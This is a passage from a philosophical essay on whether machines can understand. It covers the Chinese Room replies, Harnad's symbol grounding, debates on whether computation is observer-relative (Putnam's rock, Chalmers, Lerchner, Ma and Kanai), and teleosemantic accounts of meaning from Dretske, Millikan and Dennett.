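Searle considered the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and argued that they are nothing alike. He said the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggles follow which. But this describes the Chinese subsystem as the man experiences it, and according to the systems reply, his experience is irrelevant.

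The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes how the philosopher David Cole reversed the thought experiment. Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons would find it absurd that squirting chemicals at one another produced somebody who understood English, but they would be wrong. Likewise, the man in the room may be badly placed to judge whether his manipulation of symbols produces understanding.

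The two sides came closest to addressing their real disagreement in a 1982 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books. Dennett argued that a system may understand even if none of its parts does, just as a person can enjoy pizza without containing a part that enjoys it. Searle replied that neither the man nor the system has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols, and that he had never argued from the parts to the whole.

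This argument is better than the one about memorising the rulebook, but it no longer depends on the man. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) points out that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't imply that the whole system fails to understand it. According to Müller, Searle has set the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols does not. Pointing out the gap in Searle's inference doesn't provide that explanation.

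Researchers at Yale proposed the robot reply, in which the computer sits inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection to the things they stand for. Searle remarked that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that thinking involves more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand the symbols.

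Here too the man's ignorance shows little about the robot. A person can see even though no cell in their visual cortex knows that its signals began in an eye. But Searle is right that the robot reply makes a concession. If the camera and legs help to give the symbols meaning, the robot understands partly because of those connections and not because of its program alone, which is compatible with premise B. The reply is therefore more useful as a proposal about what else understanding requires than as a refutation of the formal argument.

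The brain simulator reply, from Berkeley and MIT, is about a program that reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker reads a story and answers questions about it. If this program doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see why the speaker does.

Searle imagined replacing the program with water pipes operated by a man who knows no Chinese. The man looks up which valves to open, each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the right answers come out at the far end. He thought it absurd to say that the man, the pipes or the two together understood anything. Just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm gets nobody wet, he argued, the pipes copy the pattern of neuron firings without the brain's power to produce mental states.

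Whether that comparison works depends on what kind of thing understanding is. A simulated storm is dry, but a simulated pocket calculator gives real answers. In the 1982 exchange, Dennett gave the example of a computer in charge of an oil refinery, which actually controls the refinery rather than simulating control of it. A simulation with the right connections could understand if understanding is like control, but not if it is more like rain, or like milk (Searle's other comparison). The water pipes don't help much in deciding between these, because nobody can really picture a plumbing system with as many connections as a brain. Dennett had a similar complaint about Searle's phrase "bits of paper", and suggested imagining the man together with the Library of Congress and all its staff.

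### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agreed with Searle that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, but thought robots might avoid this problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that works only with their shapes and can define them only with more symbols.

His example is someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that is entirely in Chinese. Every word leads to more Chinese words, which lead to others, and the search never arrives at what anything means. If Chinese is the person's second language, the task is very hard but perhaps not hopeless. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in something like this way, by drawing on a language they already spoke, their experience of the world and statistics about how often each sign occurs. But suppose the person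 has no first language, and the dictionary is all there is. Harnad thought this version impossible, and he added that access to everything ever written in Chinese wouldn't help. (His claim now comes up constantly in discussions of language models.)

Harnad's own solution starts from the senses. When a system sees horses, it forms internal copies of the images, which let it judge how similar two of them are. That isn't enough to recognise a horse, because images of horses blend gradually into those of mules and donkeys. So the system also has to learn which features reliably separate horses from everything it might confuse them with. It connects the name "horse" to the output of this learned detector, and grounds "stripes" in the same way. Other words can then inherit their grounding from the words that define them. Given the definition "zebra = horse & stripes", the system can recognise the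 first zebra it sees.

Harnad proposed neural networks for the learning step, and he didn't count them as symbol systems. His definition of a symbol system requires explicit rules, symbols that combine into longer strings, and an interpretation that works systematically for the whole system. He thought the networks of 1990 didn't meet the last two requirements. Searle could reply, correctly, that a man in a room could do a network's arithmetic by hand. But the man couldn't do a camera's work by shuffling symbols, because something has to turn light into signals before there is anything to shuffle.

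Harnad thought a robot that could identify and describe things as people do would have symbols with meanings of their own, but he admitted that this didn't guarantee subjective meaning. He also wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind. AI researchers have no reason to demand it if ungrounded symbols can produce all the performance they want. He suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, a prediction that experiments can test.

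The roboticist Luc Steels announced in 2008 that the problem had been solved. His robots had bodies and sensors, acted without human help once an experiment began, and used symbols to communicate about their surroundings. Müller was unconvinced that this answered Searle, because the programmers had decided what counted as successful communication. He separates the easy problem of reproducing what meaning enables people to do from the hard problem of explaining how anything physical gives rise to meaning, including the experience of understanding. Robots like Steels's are progress on the easy problem, which Müller thinks is the only urgent one.

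### Could the right syntax be enough?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, rejects premise B. He argued in *Syntactic semantics* (1988) that the kind of semantics needed to understand language is itself symbol manipulation. He gives the reasoning compactly in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (2007).

Syntax concerns relations among the members of a single set, such as the words of a language. Semantics concerns relations between two sets, the words $W$ and the things they stand for, $T$. Suppose a system has an internal stand-in for each thing, and call the set of stand-ins $T'$. The links between words and stand-ins serve the function of semantics, but they are syntactic by definition because they are relations within a single set, $W \cup T'$.

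Rapaport illustrates this with the psychologist Stanislas Dehaene's theory that people represent numbers as words, as numerals and as positions on a mental number line. The number line gives the words and numerals their meaning, yet all three consist of neural activity.

A toy machine shows how this might work. Its camera produces one dot for every cup on a table, and it has learned to link the word "two" with ••, "three" with ••• and "five" with •••••. Someone asks it how many cups two cups and three cups make.

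1. It follows the links from "two" to •• and from "three" to •••.
2. It joins the rows and gets •••••.
3. It follows the link from ••••• back to a word, and answers "five".

Each step depends only on the shapes of the symbols. But the machine can work out the answer and then check it, rather than just recite a stored sentence. If someone puts five cups on the table, the camera also produces •••••. According to Rapaport, having a meaning for "five" amounts to this, except that a person's network of symbols is far larger.

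Harnad's dictionary seems to pose a problem for this account. If we disconnect the camera, the same rows, joined in the same way, could stand for lengths of rope, because nothing inside the machine makes them about cups. Rapaport replies that the brain is in the same position. Everything a person learns about the world arrives as neuron firings, and nobody can compare those firings with the cups directly. Searle held that the signals from a robot's camera were only more symbols. Rapaport agrees, but says that people have only symbols too, so symbols must be enough for understanding.

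This works well against Searle's answer to the robot reply, because the limitation that Searle says prevents a robot from understanding also applies to people. It is less convincing as a defence of syntax alone. People can't inspect the causal link between a cup and their neurons from outside, but the link still exists, and it may be part of why their thoughts are about cups. If so, understanding depends on symbols together with their causes, and the argument doesn't refute B. Rapaport's main example has the same weakness. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, thought she learned language mainly by discovering that everything has a name. But she could touch and smell the things that had the names, so her case shows only that a person can learn language with little sensory contact.

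In *Can semantics be syntactic?*, Jahren (1990) defended Searle against an earlier version of Rapaport's argument, objecting that it persuades only people who already assume that strong AI is true. The step from "all that anybody gets" to "must suffice" is open to that objection, because it assumes that only the symbols in a brain matter to understanding.

### Brains as syntactic engines

Dennett takes the comparison with the brain further. He describes brains as "syntactic engines" that can mimic the competence of semantic engines, a view that he traces to his earliest work in *An overview of my work in philosophy* (2010). A semantic engine would respond directly to what things mean, and Dennett thinks such an engine is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Suppose a woman reads that her bus leaves in two minutes and starts to run. Each neuron in her head responds only to the chemicals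 that reach it and the voltage across its membrane, not to the fact about the bus. She runs at the right moment because evolution and learning have arranged these responses so that they usually suit what the words mean.

If this is correct, a whole process can have meaning even if none of its steps does, or people wouldn't understand anything either. Anyone who defends Cárdenas-García's premise by saying that a computer's parts respond only to form has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to neurons.

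Dennett's argument is weaker against Searle, because the two use "syntactic" in different senses. Dennett means that neurons respond to physical features instead of meanings. It doesn't follow that the brain works by applying formal rules to symbols, and by Harnad's strict definition it may not be a symbol system. Searle can agree with everything Dennett says about neurons and still hold that their chemistry does something that no program does.

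Searle argued in a 1982 exchange that brain processes cause mental states, and that these states are higher-level features of the brain, much as liquidity is a feature of many water molecules together. He compares the production of thought to photosynthesis. He accepts that other materials might also produce thought, and in a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books he denied ever saying that a computer couldn't be conscious because it was made of transistors. But he holds that anything that produces a mind must have causal powers equal to the brain's in the relevant respect.

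Searle doesn't identify these powers. Dennett reports that Searle allowed for a silicon device that controls a body exactly as a brain does and still has no mind. The missing power would then make no difference to anything the body does, including what it says about its own understanding. Dennett asks how Searle could then know that left-handed people have the power. Searle compares the two cases to a steam locomotive and an electric one, which can pull the same train at the same speed but work on different principles. But an engineer can open up a locomotive and find out which kind it is. Searle doesn't say what a neuroscientist should look for in a brain, or an engineer in a chip.

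Dennett accepts that the physical details can matter, because thinking has to keep up with events. If two machines ran the same program but one was a million times slower, only the faster one could steer a body through traffic. So he and Searle agree that a program in the abstract isn't enough for understanding, but they disagree about which physical facts have to be added. Searle can conclude that a program doesn't guarantee understanding, but until he can say what the brain's special powers are, he can't conclude that computers lack it.

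Dennett also has something left to explain. An evolutionary history explains why a brain's mechanical responses are useful, but it doesn't obviously explain why anything means something *to* the brain's owner, and it doesn't automatically apply to a computer. Dennett avoids part of this problem by rejecting premise C as Searle intends it. He holds that all meaning is derived, even in human minds, so he has to explain how the regress of interpreters stops.

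He also suspects that Searle's real subject was always consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who don't tie understanding to consciousness can hold that a program might produce understanding without consciousness. For those who do tie them together, explaining how a computer could understand requires explaining conscious experience, which nobody can yet do even for brains.

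## Whether computation exists only for an observer

When Searle devised the Chinese Room, he assumed that a computer at least follows formal rules, and he asked whether that is enough for understanding. Ten years later he decided that he had conceded too much. He now thought that a computer doesn't even have a syntax of its own, only electrical states that people interpret as symbols such as "1".

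If he is right, computation is observer-relative, meaning that a thing computes only because of how someone treats or describes it. A banknote, for example, is money only because people accept it as money, and no chemist could discover this by analysing the paper. Otherwise, carrying out a computation is a fact about the machine itself, like its weight. The dispute concerns implementation, the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out, the mathematical theory of computation doesn't cover this relation, so theorems about Turing machines won't settle the dispute.

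### One gate, two truth tables

Engineers build computers from small circuits called logic gates. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) describe a gate with two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are.

| First input | Second input | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
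| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A logic gate can output 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means 1, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 0 volts means 1, the same gate computes OR, because one input of 1 is enough to make the output 1. Bishop and Nasuto, who take the example from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues, conclude that what a device computes always depends partly on an observer's choice of mapping.

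The choice of convention has limits, though. If we can pick a separate convention for each of the three wires, the eight possible labellings turn the gate into eight of the sixteen possible functions of two inputs. "Exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, is not among them. Its truth table has two rows with each output, while this gate's has three rows with one output and one with the other, and renaming voltages can't change that. Bishop and Nasuto accept that the number of consistent readings shrinks as a logical system gets more complex, but they hold that some dependence on the observer always remains.

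### Searle on syntax and physics

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, asked what kind of fact about a brain could make it a computer. He argued that, on the textbook definition, a computer is anything whose states someone can treat as 0s and 1s, with changes that match the steps of a program. Other writers had imagined computers made of cogs, water pipes, trained pigeons, or cats, mice and cheese. Searle thought this should have worried them, because the definition doesn't require a computer to produce any particular physical effect. A carburettor does have to produce one, so it can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons.

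Searle concluded that everything is a computer under some description. He argued that the molecules in the wall behind him were moving in so many ways that some pattern among them must have the same form as Wordstar, a word processor of the time, so the wall was running Wordstar. He also concluded that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", and compared computers to chairs. An explorer might find a naturally formed, chair-shaped object, but it can't function as a chair until someone uses it or regards it as one.

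Preston explains that the claim about syntax is the more fundamental of the two. Searle thought a tighter definition could probably rule out the Wordstar wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations among a program's states. But he thought this wouldn't help, because a physical state would still be a computational state only when someone assigned it that role. He kept this position in his 1992 book, *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He said that "the brain is a digital computer" had no clear sense, not that it was false. In a reply in *The New York Review of Books*, he allowed that somebody might yet give it a clear sense.

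Searle also argued that programs have no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. In his view, we can't infer how two machines work from a pattern they share. He pointed out that his word processor imitated a typewriter better than any AI program imitated a brain, yet nobody thinks that typewriters work by running word-processing software.

This is a problem for the argument that computers lack meaning because they are purely syntactic. If a machine's syntax exists only in people's descriptions, being "purely syntactic" is not a fact about the machine, and describing it that way can't deprive it of meaning. Searle's argument would remove one reason to believe that a machine understands, namely that it runs the right program, but it gives no reason to believe that the machine's physical activity is meaningless.

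### Putnam's rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam presented a theorem, similar to the claim about the Wordstar wall, that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for which state comes next. An open system is anything exposed to outside influences, which includes almost any object. The theorem was a reversal for Putnam, who had done more than anyone in the 1960s to establish the idea that mental states are computational states.

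Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof before rejecting the conclusion. It relies on the principle that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because the radiation and gravity reaching it keep changing. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Let $s_1$ cover all the states the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ all those in the second, and so on up to $s_7$. Putnam matched these to an automaton that alternates between two states, but a simple traffic light works just as well:

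| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ | $s_6$ | $s_7$ |
| Light | green | amber | red | green | amber | red | green |

We can now define "green" for the rock as being in $s_1$, $s_4$ or $s_7$, "amber" as being in $s_2$ or $s_5$, and "red" as being in $s_3$ or $s_6$. Under these definitions the rock goes from green to amber to red and back to green, as the automaton's rule requires. Putnam also argued that the laws of physics and the conditions around the rock together make each state lead to the next. We can regroup the same seven states to fit any other automaton that takes no input.

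If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have a mind. For automata that do take input, Putnam made the weaker claim that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements the automaton, whatever happens inside the object. If so, implementing such an automaton requires only the right outward behaviour.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers objects that the rock matches only the record of a single run, whereas an automaton's rule also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose the traffic light stays green until a pedestrian presses a button, and nobody presses it between 12:00 and 12:07. We can match the rock to seven minutes of green, but pressing the button would have changed the light, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that. Chalmers therefore requires that the system *would* move to the right next state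 whatever state it was in and whatever input it received. Even the transitions the rock does go through fail this test, since slightly different weather might have disrupted them.

Chalmers then tried to repair Putnam's theorem. Suppose an object contains a clock, which steps through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and each new dial setting provides another series of physical states to represent parts of the automaton that the actual run never reached. Such an object implements every automaton without input, and Chalmers thinks most objects contain something that would serve as a clock and a dial. He accepts this result and concludes that automata without input are far too simple to describe a mind.

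Adding inputs to the definition was not enough either. Under this definition, a device that always outputs 0, if fitted with a dial and a memory that records every input, implements a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the result. To exclude such cases, Chalmers divides the automaton's state into several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and its next value must depend in the right way on the values of the others.

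A fake can satisfy this requirement only if every part keeps a record of all the parts. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, times as long. A fake brain would become larger than the universe in a fraction of a second. Chalmers admits that his definition should exclude even fakes that are too large to exist. He also admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory.

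This deals with the rock and the wall, but it doesn't give every device a single computation. The gate meets the requirements for AND under one mapping and for OR under another, so on Chalmers's account it implements both. This is true even if nobody has thought of either mapping, and the observer only chooses which one to mention. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* presents the possibility of several automata in one system as a problem for anyone who thinks that the right computation is enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts that one lump of matter could therefore have two minds.

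Chalmers and Searle disagree less than it seems. Searle accepted that scientists might discover a pattern of events in the brain with the same form as a running program. Chalmers calls such a pattern an implementation if it is robust enough, whereas Searle reserves the word "computation" for patterns that somebody uses or interprets. The remaining question is whether the pattern matters to having a mind.

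Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that program branches that never run can't affect experience. He imagines a robot that supposedly experiences red while looking at a red square. Its input is fixed, so its program follows one path and never runs the other branches. Someone deletes the unused branches one at a time until only a fixed sequence of states is left, which Putnam's construction can map onto any open system. If the robot's experience fades as the branches are deleted, it must have depended on code that never ran. Bishop finds this implausible, and concludes that if the robot has experiences, so does any open system.

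This is a serious puzzle about experience, but a much weaker argument about understanding. Understanding addition partly means being able to answer questions that nobody happens to ask. A recording of a child saying "two and three make five" doesn't understand addition, even though the child says the same words, and the most obvious difference is how each would respond if the question were "two and four". Deleting the unused branches would leave the robot's outward performance unchanged but remove this ability.

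### Computation as the function of a mechanism

Another reply comes from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who holds that computing systems are mechanisms and that we can identify what they compute without knowing what their states represent. According to his 2015 definition, which the *Review of Physical Computation* quotes, a computing system has the function of manipulating certain "vehicles", the physical states or signals it processes, by a rule that systems made of other materials could also follow. A calculator has this function and a rock doesn't. In the gate, the next circuit responds in the same way to 4.9 volts as to 5.1, but differently to 0.1. Those responses sort the voltages into two kinds of vehicle before anyone decides which kind to call "1".

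Piccinini argues in *Does Computation Require Representation?* that this avoids making everything a computer. A commenter there reasonably asked whether simple enzymes would still count as computers. The boundary may be unclear in such cases, but it still excludes rocks.

Piccinini deliberately separates whether something computes from whether its states have meaning, so a calculator can be a computer even if nothing inside it is about numbers. On his account, then, computing isn't enough to give a system meaning. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir defends the rival semantic view, that laptops and nervous systems compute partly because they have semantic properties. On that view, a computer has semantic properties by definition, but the fact that it computes can't explain where they came from.

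### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, develops Searle's idea into an argument about AI consciousness. Alexander Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind, begins with the standard diagram of implementation:

$$
\begin{array}{ccc}
A & \longrightarrow & A' \\
{\scriptstyle f}\,\uparrow & & \uparrow\,{\scriptstyle f} \\
p & \longrightarrow & p'
\end{array}
$$

In the bottom row, a physical circuit goes from state $p$ to state $p'$. In the top row, the computation goes from $A$ to $A'$. The mapping $f$ translates physical states into abstract ones, so $f(p) = A$ and $f(p') = A'$. The circuit implements the computation if running the circuit and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the initial state and then applying the abstract rule.

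Lerchner argues that the top row and the mapping exist in a conscious being, whom he calls the mapmaker. People form a concept such as red by picking out what many experiences have in common, then choose physical tokens to stand for it. He concludes that consciousness has to come before computation and so can't be a product of it.

Lerchner distinguishes discretization from "alphabetization" to answer the objection that circuits sort voltages into two kinds without an observer. Discretization is a physical process, as when a transistor settles at a stable voltage. Alphabetization means treating a range of physical states as one symbol from a fixed list. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts has physical effects, but it doesn't change the computation, because the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol.

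His main example is a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Depending on the key used to decode it, the sequence is a melody, the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices, or noise. Nothing about the voltages favours any of these readings.

He doesn't think putting the computer in a robot would help. A sensor turns heat into a voltage, a converter that engineers have calibrated turns the voltage into a whole number, a program calculates with the numbers, and motors turn the results into movement. The program itself deals only with numbers. He points out that connecting a weather model to live instruments doesn't turn it into weather. In his view, neural networks that go straight from sensor readings to motor commands don't escape the argument, because their chips still store every number in a finite code that people designed.

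If sorting the world into kinds always required a mapmaker, the mapmaker would need another mapmaker, and so on. Lerchner avoids this regress by saying that a living body does the sorting directly, through its metabolism, with nobody inside to read the results. If so, some physical processes can sort their surroundings without an interpreter, and he needs a separate reason to think that no machine could. That reason has to come from his views about life and experience, not from the nature of computation.

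Lerchner also assumes a lot in holding that a cluster of similar data in a network isn't a concept of red unless the system experiences red. If having concepts requires experience by definition, a machine without experience has none, however well it sorts and reasons. That definition suits "red" better than "prime number" or "mortgage", which don't seem to be the common core of any particular kind of experience.

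Lerchner's argument about mapmakers is compatible with machines doing all the intellectual work that people do. He expects AGI, defined by performance, to be a powerful "non-sentient tool", and he allows that a non-biological system with the right physical constitution could be conscious.

### Labels and causes

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) agree with Lerchner that labels depend on observers, but deny that a system's causal organisation does. They propose two criteria for when a system has a computational property in its own right.

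Their first criterion (C1) is that the property must still hold after any renaming of the system's parts that doesn't change how the system works. A heart builds up pressure and moves fluid whatever anyone calls it, but which side of a coin counts as "heads" depends on a convention. They also give the example of a triangle, which keeps its angles when someone swaps the x and y axes. For the gate, "computes AND" fails this test, while "has a high output only when both inputs are high" passes.

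The second criterion (C2) is that several parts of the system must constrain one another, and interfering with them must reveal this. The bimetallic strip from an old thermostat bends predictably when heated, however it is described, but in the simple case it has only one variable, so nothing in it constrains anything else. A Hopfield network fits this criterion better because its units are connected. Together they store several patterns and settle into one of them. If someone flips a single unit, the others may push it back, but a disturbance that crosses a certain boundary sends the whole network into a different pattern. A lookup table could list the same outputs for the same inputs, but interfering with its intermediate states wouldn't reveal this pushing and settling.

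Ma and Kanai then separate three tiers of choice that an observer makes:

- **Labels.** Someone decides whether a sequence of voltages stands for Beethoven's Fifth or for share prices. No experiment on the device could show that either label is wrong.
- **Partition.** A scientist decides where the system ends, what to measure and how to intervene, for example whether to describe neurons by their firing rates or by the voltages across their membranes. These choices can be wrong, because they lead to predictions that may fail.
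- **Grain.** Given a partition, the remaining question is how finely to divide the states. Ma and Kanai think that the system's own responses to intervention can settle this, once someone has specified a criterion.

They argue that the melody example works only for labels. If an engineer changes one voltage halfway through the sequence, what happens next depends on the device, not on whether she calls the sequence music. Lerchner treats identifying a state by what it does as another way of labelling it, but someone can be wrong about what a state does.

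A hypothetical gate shows why the tier about grain is needed. Suppose its wires can be at 0, 5 or 10 volts. The output is 10 if both inputs are 10, 0 if both are 0, and 5 in every other case. If 10 counts as 1 and anything lower as 0, the gate computes AND. If 0 counts as 0 and anything higher as 1, it computes OR. Both readings make correct predictions, and both assign 1 to the higher voltages, so the difference doesn't come from swapping the names of 1 and 0. It comes from grouping 5 volts with 0 in the first reading and with 10 in the second.

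Ma and Kanai mention effective information as one criterion. It measures how much interventions on a system determine what it does next. For a gate that always gives the same output for the same inputs, it equals the Shannon entropy of the output when every input combination is set equally often. Under either two-way grouping of the voltages, one combination in four gives a different output from the rest, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. With all three voltages kept separate, the outputs 0, 5 and 10 have probabilities of 1/9, 7/9 and 1/9, and the entropy is 0.99 bits. By this measure the three-level description is best, and the device is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate.

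Somebody still has to choose the measure, and another criterion might favour a different grain. Ma and Kanai admit this and claim only that the grain is independent of observers once the partition and the criterion are fixed. They are convincing about partitions, because experiments can expose a bad one, but less convincing about criteria, because two criteria could both describe a system's responses correctly and still select different grains. Only a theory of what the grain is supposed to explain could decide between the two criteria.

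In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto respond to Kanai's version of this view. They grant that one voltage affects another whether or not anyone is watching. But they argue that "the right causal organisation" describes a type that many different systems could share, and that because types are abstract, a mapmaker has to decide which systems belong to it.

This argument seems to prove too much. "Has a metabolism" also describes a type that many different systems share, but bacteria had metabolisms long before there were biologists to classify them. Bishop and Nasuto hold that consciousness depends on a self-maintaining, metabolic kind of organisation. If that kind is real, they can't dismiss causal organisation merely because it is a kind. They say that each instance of consciousness is identical to a particular physical process, but they still need to explain why some processes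 are relevant and others aren't.

Their other objection is about needs, and it doesn't depend on whether computation exists only for an observer. Two systems might have the same causal organisation while only one has a metabolism, and so only one has anything at stake in what happens to it. That difference could matter a great deal.

### Where this leaves meaning

Most of these authors are arguing about consciousness, and their conclusions don't automatically apply to meaning. Ma and Kanai note, for example, that a standard language model has no continuous internal activity between sessions. Perhaps this counts against the model being conscious, but it is much less clear that it counts against understanding, since someone in dreamless sleep still knows what "milk" means.

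Defenders of observer-dependence have good grounds for saying that a computation's labels don't fix what it is about. Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program that an artist connects to a strip of coloured lights, so that the position of the pieces controls the colours. The program works as before, but it no longer has anything to do with chess. Ma and Kanai's criteria can't be used to determine what the program is about in either case, because whatever survives every change of labels is the same in both. The criteria show at most that a computer can have its own organisation and possibly its own formal rules. This doesn't affect Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for meaning.

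But the two uses of the chess program also differ in what the computer is connected to, and those connections are as physical as the circuits. Lerchner accepts that sensors and motors can link a robot's internal symbols to things in the world, and that this solves what he calls the referential part of Harnad's grounding problem. He denies only that the robot makes sense of anything for itself, which he explains in terms of experience. He has therefore conceded a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether a robot's states can be about heat or cups, rather than whether the robot feels anything.

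Engineers arguably gave the robot's temperature readings their meaning when they calibrated the sensor, but once it is running, its reading rises because the room gets warmer, whether or not anybody looks at it. Ma and Kanai count such causal links as part of a system's own structure and exclude only what an interpreter stipulates. However, the number of rings in a tree also depends on its age without anyone's help, and few people would say the rings mean anything to the tree.

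## Whether a machine can have meanings nobody gave it

Tree rings can't be mistaken, even when they mislead a forester. If a drought keeps a tree from adding a ring one year, anyone who counts the rings will get its age wrong, but the trunk just has the rings that its history produced. A belief, by contrast, can itself be false, as when someone believes there is milk in the fridge and there isn't any.

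We can use this difference to ask what original meaning requires. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a system's ability to get things right amounts to "something approximating meaning" only if the system can also get them wrong. So what could make a machine's state wrong, other than a person deciding what it should mean?

Most of the detailed answers appeal to functions. A heart that has stopped pumping still obeys the laws of physics, but it fails to do what hearts are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories on which a mental state's content (what it is about) depends at least partly on biological functions of this kind.

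### Doorbells, bacteria and rats

Dretske began with natural meaning, his term for what one thing indicates about another. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) explains it with Dretske's example of a doorbell. A ring normally indicates that somebody is pressing the button. When a short circuit sets the bell off, the ring doesn't indicate this, so natural meaning is never false. We call the ring a false alarm because people gave the bell the function of signaling that somebody is pressing the button. If they had installed the same bell to warn of short circuits, the ring would have been correct.

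Dretske thought that functions like the doorbell's, which people assign, couldn't explain thought. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* reproduces a passage in which he compares explaining the mind to writing a recipe. Just as a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient, a recipe for thought can't include somebody's interpretation, because interpreting is already thinking. He therefore needed functions that nobody assigns.

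Feser (2010) notes that such functions most plausibly come from biological need. Dretske's example was a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. The magnets line it up with the earth's magnetic field, which points north and downwards in northern waters, so it swims away from the surface, where the oxygen would poison it. If a student holds a bar magnet over a dish of these bacteria and they swim up to the surface and die, something has gone wrong, even if nobody assigned the magnets a function.

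The error is harder to identify. If the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, they worked perfectly and the bacteria were just unlucky. There was an error only if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is less oxygen.

According to DeLancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan chooses between these by holding that the content of a representation depends on how something uses it, not on how it came about. The user, or "consumer", can be another part of the same organism. In the bacterium, it is the swimming machinery, which has helped bacteria survive only when the magnets pointed towards less oxygen. The magnets therefore represent the direction of less oxygen, and near the bar magnet they misrepresent it.

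Animal signals work in the same way. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* describes vervet monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call means "leopard" because running into a tree helps a monkey survive when a leopard is nearby. If there is no leopard, the call is false, whatever made the monkey give it.

Millikan defines a thing's "proper function" historically, as roughly whatever earlier things of its kind did that helps to explain why there are more of them. Today's bacteria have magnets because their ancestors' magnets led them away from oxygen. Millikan applies the same definition to learned behaviour, customs, words and artefacts. A doorbell has a proper function too, since manufacturers keep copying a design that has alerted people to visitors. So she and Dretske agree that the ring from the short circuit is an error, but Dretske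 thinks the purposes of the people who assigned the function "taint" it, while Millikan uses one definition for bells and bacteria.

Dretske's account of beliefs relies on learning. Suppose a rat is in a cage where a click comes just before food drops into a tray. At first, a pattern of activity in the rat's brain, C, indicates that food (F) is coming but has no effect on what the rat does. After a few of the clicks, the rat happens to go to the tray (a movement, M) and finds food, and conditioning links C to M. In Stich's summary, C comes to cause M *because* it indicates F, and indicating F is now its function. If a technician later plays the click when there is no food, the rat has made a mistake. Dretske counted states like C as beliefs, or at least the beginnings of beliefs.

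This account requires a state that indicates something, a behaviour, and a process that connects the two because of what the state indicates, but it does not require cells or metabolism.

### The coin-slot machine and the sleeper's robot

Dennett accepts that meaning depends on functions, but he doubts that the functions people assign differ deeply from those nature supplies. His first example is a drinks machine in the United States with a device for testing coins. When someone puts in a quarter, the device goes into a state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless metal slugs also put the device into state Q, and we call these cases errors.

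Now somebody ships the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued from 1966 to 1984 have the same size, weight and metal as American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine responds to coins exactly as before, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct, and an American quarter counts as a slug.

Following Millikan, Dennett thinks the moment the state's meaning changed depends on why the machine is there, so nobody could determine it by examining the device. If the owner of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, it correctly identifies the first one it accepts. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a coin means nothing, though people may soon notice that it is useful and start using it to detect quarter-balboas.

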